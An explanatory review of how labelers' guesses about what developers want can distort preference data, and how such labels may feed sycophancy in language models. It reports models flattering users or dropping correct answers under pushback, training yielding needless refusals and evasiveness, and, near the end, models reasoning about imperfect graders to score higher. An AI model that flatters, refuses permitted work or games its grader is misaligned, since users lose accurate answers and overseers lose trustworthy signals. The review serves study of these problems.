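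Small changes in wording also produced large differences in ratings in PluriHarms. One person rated two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and 0. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Three pairs are too few to show how common this is in safety labeling generally.

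None of the four types quite describes a labeler who prefers the ibuprofen explanation but chooses the refusal to please the company. If they do this every time, their answers will look like a genuine preference. The research is more relevant to labelers who have no opinion. They have no preference to override, so a hint about what the company wants might decide their answer even if it would not sway a pharmacist. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test this, since neither dataset includes random variation in what people believed the researchers wanted.

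Removing inconsistent labelers flipped nearly a fifth of the majority verdicts on harm. Labelers who were more consistent than average gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. The researchers see this as a sign that unstable judgments make the combined labels too permissive. But someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent by 15 points, so strict raters may pass the consistency check more easily, whether they are sincerely strict or assume that the developer wants them to be. The flipped verdicts therefore don't show which group was closer to reporting its own judgment.

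Low effort probably explains some of the inconsistency. But Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the content and wording of the items. They leave open whether removing inconsistent labelers would produce a better reward model.

### Do people notice when their choice is reversed?

Unsettled preferences might also explain an experiment in which people defended answers they had rejected. Psychologists call it choice blindness when people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another. In the original experiments, participants picked the face they found more attractive from photographs, which researchers then secretly switched. Participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time.

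In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted this method to preference labeling. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After half of their choices, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to explain why. For four of the 20 pairs, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases, or 9%.

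Some participants defended in detail an answer they had not chosen. One had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus became associated with Lucifer. The next page showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

Wu writes that the effect "cannot be attributed to demand characteristics", but the experiment did not test this. Wu did not vary what participants thought the researcher wanted or compare this page with one that invited them to report mistakes. To support the statement, Wu cites an earlier study of choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people.

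The procedure gave participants several reasons not to mention a swap they had noticed. The page stated their supposed choice as a fact, and they had to write an explanation that met a minimum length. All had approval ratings of at least 95% on Prolific, which they presumably wanted to keep. Someone who noticed the swap might have blamed a misclick or a software fault and written something acceptable to move on. Orne's "pact of ignorance" between participants and researchers would predict similar behaviour.

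The written explanations suggest that some people noticed the swaps, or at least remembered their original choice. In 69 cases (34.5%), the explanation described the answer the person had chosen, although the page showed the other one. Overall, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Nine never objected during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire at the end. They may have stayed silent on purpose, or the questionnaire may have helped them work it out. Wu acknowledges that asking for an explanation may have pressured people to give one regardless.

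Compliance is unlikely to account for the whole result. Even if all 69 of those explanations came from people who noticed the swap and said nothing, that would leave 113 of the 200 swaps (56.5%) unexplained. In 42 of these, people based their explanation on the content of the swapped answer, and in the other 71 their explanation was too vague to match to either answer. People plausibly missed many of these swaps, but the 91% figure probably overstates how often they did.

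For Wu, it hardly matters whether people notice an error and stay silent or don't notice it at all, because a labeling platform would record the same wrong label either way. But the difference matters for finding the cause. The developer could make objecting easier if people are staying silent, but a button to report errors won't help if they don't notice them.

The swap also took place after participants had chosen, so the experiment doesn't show that their original clicks were guesses. But it shows that people can give convincing reasons for choices they never made. A labeler who writes that the ibuprofen refusal is "clear and responsible" may not have chosen it for that reason. Developers therefore can't rely on written explanations to rule out guessing.

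### What follows from the missing experiment

The experiments on AI training support some of the steps by which a cue could change a label. People change their choices when they understand that an AI will learn from those choices, and their beliefs about a model's abilities probably affect which behaviour they prefer. Researchers have not shown that beliefs about what the developer wants change preference or safety labels. They also did not study people in the position of the labelers interviewed in Venezuela or India. Most participants took part in one or two sessions and had no continuing job to lose.

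Estimates of the effect for labelers therefore have to rely on research on ordinary participants, where the average effect was small and the range wide. Developers who treat labels as the labelers' own judgment and critics who dismiss them as mostly guesses about what the developer wants are both making untested assumptions. Developers also have no reliable figure for correcting their labels to account for such guessing.

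A small experiment could easily miss a difference of 0.21 standard deviations. Under the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 360 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Dandekar and colleagues analysed only 46 people per group, and Wu tested only 50 in total.

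## Why does averaging over many labelers not remove a shared guess?

Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, such as misclicks, but an error that most labelers share stays in the average. A larger sample therefore doesn't help a developer who has only one group of labelers, all making the same guess, although it does help researchers detect a small difference between two groups. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this.

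### A model of the ibuprofen choice

Let $u$ be the labeler's own margin for Answer A, the refusal, over Answer B, the explanation. Let $e$ be the margin that the labeler thinks the developer wants, and let $w$, between 0 and 1, be the weight the labeler puts on that guess. The probability of choosing the refusal is

$$P(A) = \sigma\big((1-w)\,u + w\,e\big)$$

The margins use the same scale as the Bradley–Terry reward gap, so zero means an even split and a negative margin favours the explanation.

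Suppose $u = -0.4$, so that 40% of labelers choose the refusal if they report their own judgment. Suppose also that they all think the company strongly prefers refusals, with $e = 2$. A labeler who cared only about the company's wishes would choose the refusal 88% of the time. These labelers care mostly about their own judgment, so $w = 0.3$. The combined margin is $0.7 \times (-0.4) + 0.3 \times 2 = 0.32$, so 58% choose the refusal.

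The majority flips when the combined margin reaches zero, at $w = 0.4/2.4$, or one sixth. Labelers can therefore give their own judgment almost five times as much weight as the guess and still reverse the result. The average demand effect in the meta-analysis by Coles and colleagues would move the margin by about 0.38, which corresponds to a $w$ of 0.16 in this example, slightly too little to flip the majority.

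Hiring more labelers makes the estimate of 58% more precise. With 100 labelers the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is about 1 point, but the estimate never moves back towards 40%. A majority vote actually gets worse as the group grows:

| Number of labelers | Chance of a majority for the refusal, own judgment only | Chance of a majority for the refusal, with the shared guess |
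|---|---|---|
| 11 | 25% | 71% |
| 101 | 2% | 95% |
| 1,001 | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% |

Good statistical practice doesn't prevent this. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule of thumb by which a developer needs roughly 410 votes to detect a 58–42 preference reliably. A developer who collected that many would have a 90% chance of a statistically significant result in favour of the refusal, even though most of the labelers think it is the worse answer.

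### Why the labels can't reveal the guess

The developer sees one number for the ibuprofen pair, the 58%, while the model has three unknowns. Very different groups of labelers could have produced the same result:

| Own margin $u$ | Guess $e$ | Weight $w$ | Would choose the refusal on own judgment | Recorded choices of the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.00 | 2 | 0.44 | 27% | 58% |
| −0.40 | 2 | 0.30 | 40% | 58% |
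| 0.32 | Any | 0 | 58% | 58% |
| 0.89 | −1 | 0.30 | 71% | 58% |

In the third row, no labeler is guessing what the company wants. In the last row, labelers like the refusal but think the company wants helpful answers, so the recorded labels understate their support for refusing. Labeling thousands of other pairs doesn't resolve this, because each pair has its own $u$ and $e$.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a more general result. They describe a person as a set of preferences plus a "planner", which turns those preferences into choices and includes any biases. For any behaviour and any set of preferences, some planner would produce that behaviour from those preferences.

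To recover labelers' preferences from their choices, a developer has to assume something about how people choose, and can't get that assumption from the choices alone. Picking the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann argue that "people wanted exactly what they chose" is always among the simplest explanations, however biased the people were. Its simplicity is therefore no evidence that labelers chose what they preferred.

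Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, reach a similar conclusion about people who learn by trial and error. If a slot machine pays out half the time and a player mistakes one loss in five for a win, the player will perceive wins 60% of the time and behave exactly like an unbiased player at a machine that really pays out 60% of the time. Someone who sees only which machines the player chooses can't tell the two cases apart better than chance.

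The slot machine player misreads the results, whereas a guessing labeler may read both answers correctly and report something other than their own judgment. The cases are alike only in that different causes lead to identical choices. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer who can change the payouts can detect some kinds of bias, but not all. A developer would likewise have to change something about the task, because collecting more labels wouldn't help.

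### How much independent information do many labelers provide?

Labelers' guesses needn't be identical to cause trouble. Suppose each labeler's guess has variance $s^2$, which measures how widely guesses spread, and any two guesses have correlation $r$. The average of $n$ guesses then has variance

$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

If the guesses are independent, $r$ is zero and the variance of the average approaches zero as $n$ grows. If $r$ is 0.3, the variance never falls below 30% of its value for a single labeler. Ten labelers then provide as much information as 2.7 independent ones, and a thousand provide as much as 3.3.

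The formula describes the spread around the average guess. If that average is wrong, averaging won't remove the error, even when labelers guess independently. This could happen if labelers who had never communicated all assumed, from general knowledge, that AI companies fear lawsuits.

Researchers have measured correlated errors in AI judges, which developers increasingly use in place of labelers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) used trusted labels to check ten AI judges' choices between answers. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three of the most advanced models, each from a different company, were right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%),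 whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

These figures don't apply to people, who haven't all learned from similar training data. Lee found that correlated votes added negligible variance on Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public compare chatbots. This is somewhat reassuring about human votes in general, but Arena's voters have no reviewer to satisfy, and a shift that affected all of them equally wouldn't show up as extra variance.

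### What makes labelers guess alike?

Shared instructions give every labeler the same cues. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets of questions that crowdworkers wrote after reading a few examples. On average, about 73% of the examples for a dataset followed a single pattern, such as starting with "How long", and about 60% of the workers' own questions followed it too. When the researchers left out the examples in two of the tasks, the pattern became much less common. These workers were writing questions rather than labeling, and may have copied the examples for convenience, but the study shows that a few examples can shift a large group's responses in the same direction.

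Gold items can have a similar effect, because labelers learn from the answers. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, randomly assigned 255 online workers to five versions of a task in which they judged whether products matched a search. The correct answer was "Not Matching" for 83% of the ordinary items. The versions differed only in their gold items, and the share with that answer ranged from 8% to 84%. Workers who got a gold item wrong saw the correct answer and the reason for it.

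Workers who saw more "Not Matching" gold items used that label more readily. They correctly applied it to 70% of the items that deserved it in the version with the fewest such gold items, and to 83% in the version with the most. Their individual accuracy also rose, from 69% to 79%. But the majority vote was most accurate, at 87.7%, when about half the gold items were "Not Matching". When 84% were, the majority vote was only 85% accurate, even though individual workers were more accurate.

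A crowd's combined answer can become less accurate even as its members improve, if their mistakes overlap more. Le and colleagues didn't measure how correlated the mistakes were, though, and the difference is under three percentage points. Only 116 workers passed the initial training. Those workers may also have been learning how common each answer was rather than what somebody wanted. For a question like the ibuprofen pair, labelers can't easily separate the two, because the developer decides which answer counts as correct.

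Reviewer feedback probably works the same way. If one reviewer corrects 50 labelers, their guesses will tend to converge on that reviewer's view, whether or not the developer shares it.

Collecting more labels from the same people doesn't add independent guesses. In Anthropic's 2022 project, where about 20 workers produced most of the data, a few people with the same idea of what Anthropic wanted could have had a large influence. Labelers can also share an error without guessing what anyone wants. Bai and colleagues noticed that these workers often preferred answers with broken web links, presumably because few of them clicked the links.

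### How agreement filters can keep the people who guess

Many developers remove labelers who often disagree with the rest. This can catch careless workers, but it can also remove people who report their own judgment when most others are guessing what the developer wants.

Suppose 60 of 100 labelers always choose the refusal on contested medical questions because they think the company wants it. The other 40 report their own judgment and choose the refusal 40% of the time. On a typical question, 76 of the 100 choose the refusal. The 60 guessers always agree with the majority, while the others agree with it only 40% of the time.

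If half of all items are contested and everyone agrees on the rest, the labelers who report their own judgment match the majority on 70% of items. A developer who requires 75% agreement will drop all 40 of them. The refusal's share of choices on contested questions then rises from 76% to 100%, and the remaining labelers agree on every item. If only 30% of items are contested, the same labelers match the majority 82% of the time and keep their jobs. The filter therefore does the most damage in projects with many contested questions.

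Munir and colleagues describe the general problem as mistaking "manufactured consensus" for data quality. They point out that a project can reach a high agreement score on a subjective task only by removing the labels or people that diverge.

Dissenting labelers aren't always right. According to *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), only some disagreement comes from labelers who are better informed or have more at stake. Other dissenters may be inexperienced or may have misread the task, so a developer who kept every dissenting label would keep their mistakes too.

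Checking whether labelers agree with themselves doesn't catch those who guess consistently either. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that these checks also miss people who consistently interpret a word like "helpful" in an unintended way.

A second round of review may not help if the reviewers share the labelers' guess. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026, *JABER*) analyse this problem mathematically. Suppose reviewers approve a correct label 73% of the time, but a shared bias makes them approve a particular wrong label just as often. After 15 approvals and 5 rejections, a developer who treats the reviews as independent evidence would be more than 99.9% sure that the wrong label was correct.

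A developer who knows that a bias might exist can avoid this false certainty but still can't be sure whether the label is correct. For example, the developer might start out thinking that the label has a 50% chance of being correct and that the bias has a 30% chance of being present. Repeated reviews then raise its confidence in the label to about 70%, where it stays no matter how many more reviews are added.

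### When does a shared guess do little harm?

A shared guess matters less when one answer is clearly better. If the refusal were also rude and confusing, labelers' own margin might be −4, and only 2% would choose it on their own judgment. The same guess, with the same weight, would raise that share to 10%. The reward model would learn a smaller gap but still score the explanation higher. Ghafouri and colleagues also think labels are most trustworthy when the difference in quality is clear.

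With $e = 2$ and $w = 0.3$, the guess reverses the majority only if more than about 30% of labelers already favour the refusal. Lee's data give a rough idea of how often people are closely divided. Among pairs of chatbots with at least 200 votes on Chatbot Arena, 17.6% were within 10 percentage points of an even split. The figure was 41% on a similar site for computer code. Both percentages are based on each pair's total votes over many questions, so they don't show how often people are divided over two particular answers.

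Accurate guesses are also harmless if the developer wants labelers to apply its policy, though not if it wants to learn what they think.

Guesses also do little damage if they vary independently around the labelers' own view, because averaging then mostly cancels them out. Suppose some labelers think the company wants more caution than they do, others think it wants less, and the average guess equals their own margin of −0.4. If the guesses have a standard deviation of 2 and a weight of 0.3, about 41% of labelers choose the refusal, compared with 40% without guessing.

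Changing the format of the question doesn't remove a shared guess. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) recommends asking people to compare items, partly because a majority vote discards the minority's labels. But it notes that comparisons and majority votes both estimate the group's average view, so neither removes a bias in that average.

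### What could a wrong guess teach a model?

A model might learn to refuse harmless requests. Developers have reported this problem after training on human labels, though they haven't shown that guessing caused it. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) write in *Constitutional AI* that Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and that after one objectionable request it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. They concluded that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests.

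When workers were trying to provoke bad behaviour, Anthropic asked them to pick the more harmful of two replies. An evasive reply would usually be the less harmful one, so workers could reward evasiveness just by following the instructions. They may have assumed that Anthropic wanted evasiveness, but the instructions are a simpler explanation.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) say in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that labelers without precise guidance may fall back on "personal biases", which can make a model overly cautious or judgmental. In one of their experiments, some labelers favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which was useless to people elsewhere. They may have been thinking only of American users, or may have assumed that OpenAI would want a hotline number in every such reply. Mu and colleagues didn't test either explanation,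 so the link between guessing what OpenAI wants and needless refusals is still a hypothesis.

One-sided political caution is more speculative. Labelers might believe that a company fears complaints from one party's supporters more than from the other's. They could then favor hedged answers when a user criticizes the first party and direct answers when a user makes the same criticism of the second. Each label would look reasonable, and the imbalance would appear only when someone compared matching questions about both parties. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI looked for this pattern in their papers, and labelers' own politics could also produce it.

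Another hypothesis is that a shared guess could make a safety classifier too permissive. If many labelers believed, as Gonzalo did in Venezuela, that the requester defined hate speech more narrowly than they did, and adjusted their answers to fit, the classifier would learn to allow posts that the labelers themselves found hateful.

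## How does labeler guessing resemble and feed sycophancy in models?

Labels can also affect how readily a model agrees with its users. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what the person it is addressing wants to hear, at the cost of accuracy or good judgment. For example, a user might write, "I'm on a blood thinner, but I think ibuprofen is fine for my back." A sycophantic chatbot agrees, even if it would have given the correct warning to a user who expressed no opinion. A labeler who guesses what the developer wants goes through similar steps:

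| Step | Guessing labeler | Sycophantic model |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | The guidelines discuss harm at length | The user says ibuprofen is fine |
| What the cue suggests | The company likes refusals | The user would like agreement |
| Reward | The label passes review and the labeler gets paid | The answer scores well, so training makes similar answers more likely |
| Possible cost | The developer doesn't learn what the labeler thinks | The user doesn't learn about the risk of bleeding |

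Labelers and models are both graded only on their output. A reviewer can't see a labeler's motive, and a reward model can't distinguish an answer that agrees with the user because of the evidence from one that agrees because of the user's opinion.

But labelers who guess are usually trying to please the developer, whereas sycophantic answers please the user, and the developer may not want such answers. OpenAI's Model Spec, for instance, explicitly discourages sycophancy. A labeler who knows this might give a flattering answer a lower rating even if they enjoyed reading it. In that case, guessing what the developer wants would make the model less sycophantic.

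Labelers also have intentions and need the money, and they can deliberately click an answer they know they don't prefer. Training, by contrast, can make a model more agreeable even if nothing inside it represents the user's approval. The model may have learned only that agreement tends to follow a stated opinion.

### How labels could lead to sycophancy

Labels could make a model sycophantic in at least three ways:

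- Labelers may prefer answers that agree with their own opinions.
- Labelers may reward an agreeable tone because they think the developer wants a chatbot that people enjoy using.
- The model may learn a general policy of working out what its grader wants, and then treat users in the same way.

Only the explanation about tone requires labelers to guess what the developer wants. It also has the least evidence, because the main studies of sycophancy did not vary what labelers believed about the developer. There is better evidence that people reward agreement, but it often doesn't show why.

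### Do preference labels favour agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, provided the first systematic evidence that preference data favour agreement with users. They first tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and all five were sycophantic. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, the chatbots' accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

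The researchers then looked for a cause in 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's 2022 dataset. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model used these features to predict which answer the labeler had chosen. It was right 71.3% of the time on comparisons it had not seen, about as often as a large preference model that Anthropic had trained on the same data.

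Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of the labeler's choice, though not always the best. Labelers also favoured truthful answers. Other things being equal, no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. A 6-point shift turns an even split into 56–44, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry reward gap of only 0.24.

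Anthropic's workers chose between replies to their own messages, so a reply that matched the user's beliefs also matched something the worker had written. This fits the idea that people like replies that agree with them. But a worker who thought Anthropic wanted a friendly assistant could have made the same choices, and nothing in the dataset distinguishes the two explanations.

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues asked people to judge answers to someone else's mistaken belief. They collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that agreed with the user, simply corrected the user, or corrected the user with an explanation. The preference model for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on both human and AI judgments, scored the agreeing answer above the simple correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest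 misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Their mistakes are weak evidence that they wanted to please anyone, because many may have believed the false answers. They couldn't look anything up, and the researchers had made those answers persuasive by generating 4,096 versions of each and keeping the one that a preference model scored highest.

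Using such a preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to adjust its feedback on a text to match the user's opinion of it. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so preference labels can't have been the only cause.

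### When does training amplify a preference for agreement?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when training on a reward makes a model more sycophantic. They considered prompts in which the user signals a false belief and sorted the answers into those that endorse the belief and those that don't. They made the idealised assumptions that the developer has unlimited labels, that the reward model can fit any pattern in them, and that training finds the best balance between a high reward and the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

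Under these assumptions, the trained model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the probability under the starting model, $r$ is the reward, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. $\beta$ measures how hard the developer optimises, and is larger when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weaker. Training therefore multiplies the probability of every answer by a factor that grows with its reward.

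Let $p$ be the probability that the starting model agrees with the false belief. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over its agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over its other answers. The formula above then gives

$$\text{change in the probability of agreement} = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Training makes the model more sycophantic on that prompt exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. When the developer optimises only gently, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers get a higher average reward than corrections.

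Suppose the starting model agrees that ibuprofen is fine 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.24 higher than every correction, which is the gap a 56–44 split among labelers would produce. With the same labels, agreement rises to 24% if $\beta$ is 1, 40% if $\beta$ is 4, and 74% if $\beta$ is 10. A slight preference among labelers can therefore become a strong tendency in the model. The effect is small if the starting model almost never agrees, because $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero.

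Optimising harder doesn't always increase sycophancy. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% are excellent and score 3. Agreeing answers have the higher average reward, and agreement rises if $\beta$ is 1. If $\beta$ is 2, the few excellent corrections gain so much probability that agreement falls.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward back to the labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction can create a reward gap between the two kinds of answer. For each such pair, they convert the share of labelers who choose the agreeing answer into log odds, and they average these over all the pairs. If labelers' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, this average has the same sign as the gap in average reward. If the choices fit only roughly, the average reliably shows the sign of the gap only when it is large enough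 to outweigh the errors in the fit.

Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than corrections. Suppose labelers favor the agreeing answer 60–40 in nine pairs out of ten but favor the correction 99–1 in the tenth, perhaps because the agreeing answer gives obviously dangerous advice. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but their average reward is 0.09 lower.

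The theory works the same way whatever reason labelers have for favouring agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that some labelers prefer a supportive answer even when they know the user is wrong, while others share the user's mistake and prefer the answer that matches their own belief. They conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, but they haven't tested this. If labelers favour agreement only because they like having their own views confirmed, the preference should weaken when somebody else does the labeling. But labelers who believe the developer wants an agreeable tone would probably favour agreement whether or not they wrote the prompt.

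#### The experiments and the proposed correction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that corrected the user. They then scored the answers with three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

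The instructions may have affected this figure, because a model told to support the user may also write in a more encouraging style. The researchers acknowledge that reward models could be responding to that style instead of the agreement.

They then had a different model write several answers to each prompt and used the reward model to pick the best one. As the number of answers increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This test is fairly easy to pass, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. It shows that the measured bias carries over to another model's answers, but not why the labelers behind the reward model favoured agreement.

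The proposed correction subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief, where

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the ibuprofen example, the penalty is 0.24, which cancels the reward gap and returns agreement to 20%. Shapira and colleagues proved that the penalty prevents any increase in sycophancy while changing the result of ordinary training as little as possible. It doesn't remove the sycophancy the starting model already had.

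The penalty also depends on software that can recognise when a user is wrong and when an answer endorses the mistake. Users often only imply what they believe, and a model in training may find ways to agree that the software doesn't detect. Shapira and colleagues did not test their version of the penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman showing that a simpler penalty on agreement reduced sycophancy.

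### What happened when OpenAI trained on users' ratings?

Ratings can encourage sycophancy even when no paid labeler is guessing what a company wants. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

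The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

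ChatGPT users rate answers to their own questions and don't lose income if OpenAI dislikes a rating, so the episode is good evidence that people reward agreement for their own reasons. It is weaker evidence of how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the users who tried the new model before its release seemed to like it.

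Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, though they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. They knew the Model Spec well, so they were judging the model partly by what OpenAI had said it wanted. OpenAI released the update despite their concerns because the users' reactions were positive. The testers still came closer to noticing the problem than the users did, which suggests that people who apply a developer's stated policy can sometimes counteract a preference for flattery.

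### How much sycophancy comes from preference training?

Two studies of openly released models suggest that preference labels only partly explain sycophancy. Both compared versions of the same models saved at different stages of training, including supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers before the developer trains it on preferences.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three models on three measures of sycophancy. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. This is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theory that training can raise or lower sycophancy depending on which answers the reward favours.

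Sycophancy can also grow at a stage that doesn't use preference labels. In one of the models, OLMo 3, preference training raised agreement with users' opinions by 2.2 points. A later stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raised it by 11.7 points.

These results don't rule out human preferences as a cause of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly each text activated a sycophancy-related pattern inside the models. In the preference data for all three models, the chosen answers activated this pattern more than the rejected ones did. Other AI models that had been through preference training themselves wrote much of the material for supervised fine-tuning, so the labels used to train them may have had an indirect influence that the study couldn't measure. The three models studied were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

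Different kinds of sycophancy may have different origins. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions, sometimes putting a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question. The claim had some influence even on models trained only to predict text, and it had more when it came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong.

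These models behaved differently when the user objected to an answer they had already given. When the user said only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the models without further training mostly kept their answer. Every version with further training gave up correct answers more often than the version it started from. When the user named a wrong alternative, the trained versions switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had originally answered correctly. When the same sentence came before the question, they changed only 12–52% of their answers.

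Several of the trained models gave up answers they had been nearly certain of about as often as answers they had barely preferred. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance, since a model weighing evidence should hold on more firmly to answers it is confident about. This looks like a labeler dropping their own judgment as soon as a reviewer objects. But the models already did this after supervised fine-tuning, so they may have learned it from example answers that apologise and back down, rather than from preference labels. Preference training later increased the behaviour in one model family and reduced it in another.

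### How sycophantic are current models?

More recent models are still sycophantic, but how they compare depends on what the user says. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including GPT-6 Astra, in about 760,000 short exchanges. In one part of the study, a model judged whether the behaviour in a short story was wrong. The user then responded in one of several ways, and the model gave its verdict again. Models sometimes change their verdicts even without a comment from the user, so the researchers measured how often each model did this and subtracted it from the results.

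| Model | Extra changes of verdict when the user states the opposite opinion fairly confidently | Extra changes of verdict when the user mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 points | 21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 points | 15.2 points |

Across the ten models in the main comparison, how far a model moved in response to an opinion was almost unrelated to how far it moved when challenged. Claude Opus 5 did not move in either case. A developer who tested only one kind of pressure could therefore easily pick the wrong model as the least sycophantic.

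Models are also less stable on questions they find difficult than the averages suggest. When a model's verdicts were divided, an opposing opinion changed them about 40 points more often than when the model was certain. On the ten stories that divided Claude Sonnet 5 most evenly, the effect was 91.7 points. These moral questions have no agreed correct answer, so changing a verdict was not necessarily a mistake. Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where they could check whether the changed answers were correct. One model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work.

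In *FIGS*, a test of 500 longer conversations by Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), an AI plays a user who presses the chatbot over five messages. In one conversation, the user is anxious about a performance review and wants help justifying the manipulation of test data. Another AI scores whether the chatbot keeps to the facts and, separately, whether it responds appropriately to the user's feelings.

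The eight models in the study tended to give in to the user as a conversation went on. When instructed to put accuracy first, they became cold and dismissive instead. The test's failure rates probably overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and kept the one that made a DeepSeek model fail when the other did not.

The separate scores matter if labelers penalise flattery because they think the developer wants them to. Such labelers might mark down any expression of sympathy, even a brief and appropriate one. A model trained on their labels could learn to be cold, and a test that treats sympathy as sycophancy would count this as an improvement. Pulipaka and colleagues did not study labelers, so this is only a possible consequence of guessing.

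### Do models respond to demand characteristics?

According to a 2026 argument, Orne's idea of demand characteristics also applies to models. Models learn from text that describes RLHF, reward models and safety tests. During later training, a model may therefore recognise that it is in a test and reason about what the grader will reward, much like a psychology student who has read the researcher's papers before joining a study. If the grader is imperfect, an answer designed to suit it can score higher than an honest attempt at the task. Reinforcement learning then makes such reasoning more common, even though the developer never asked for it.

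On this view, knowledge about testing and a flawed grader are enough, even if the model has no hidden goal or even a desire for reward. There is some evidence for this, since one experimental model wrote about the scoring of its work far more often late in reinforcement learning than early on.

Other explanations fit the same observation. The model might have a goal of its own and reason about the grader to protect that goal. It might just be following instructions closely and treating hints about the grader as part of the task. What a model writes about grading may also have little effect on its final answer. Researchers could compare these explanations by removing the signs that the model is in a test, or by creating tasks in which the highest-scoring answer is clearly not what the user asked for.

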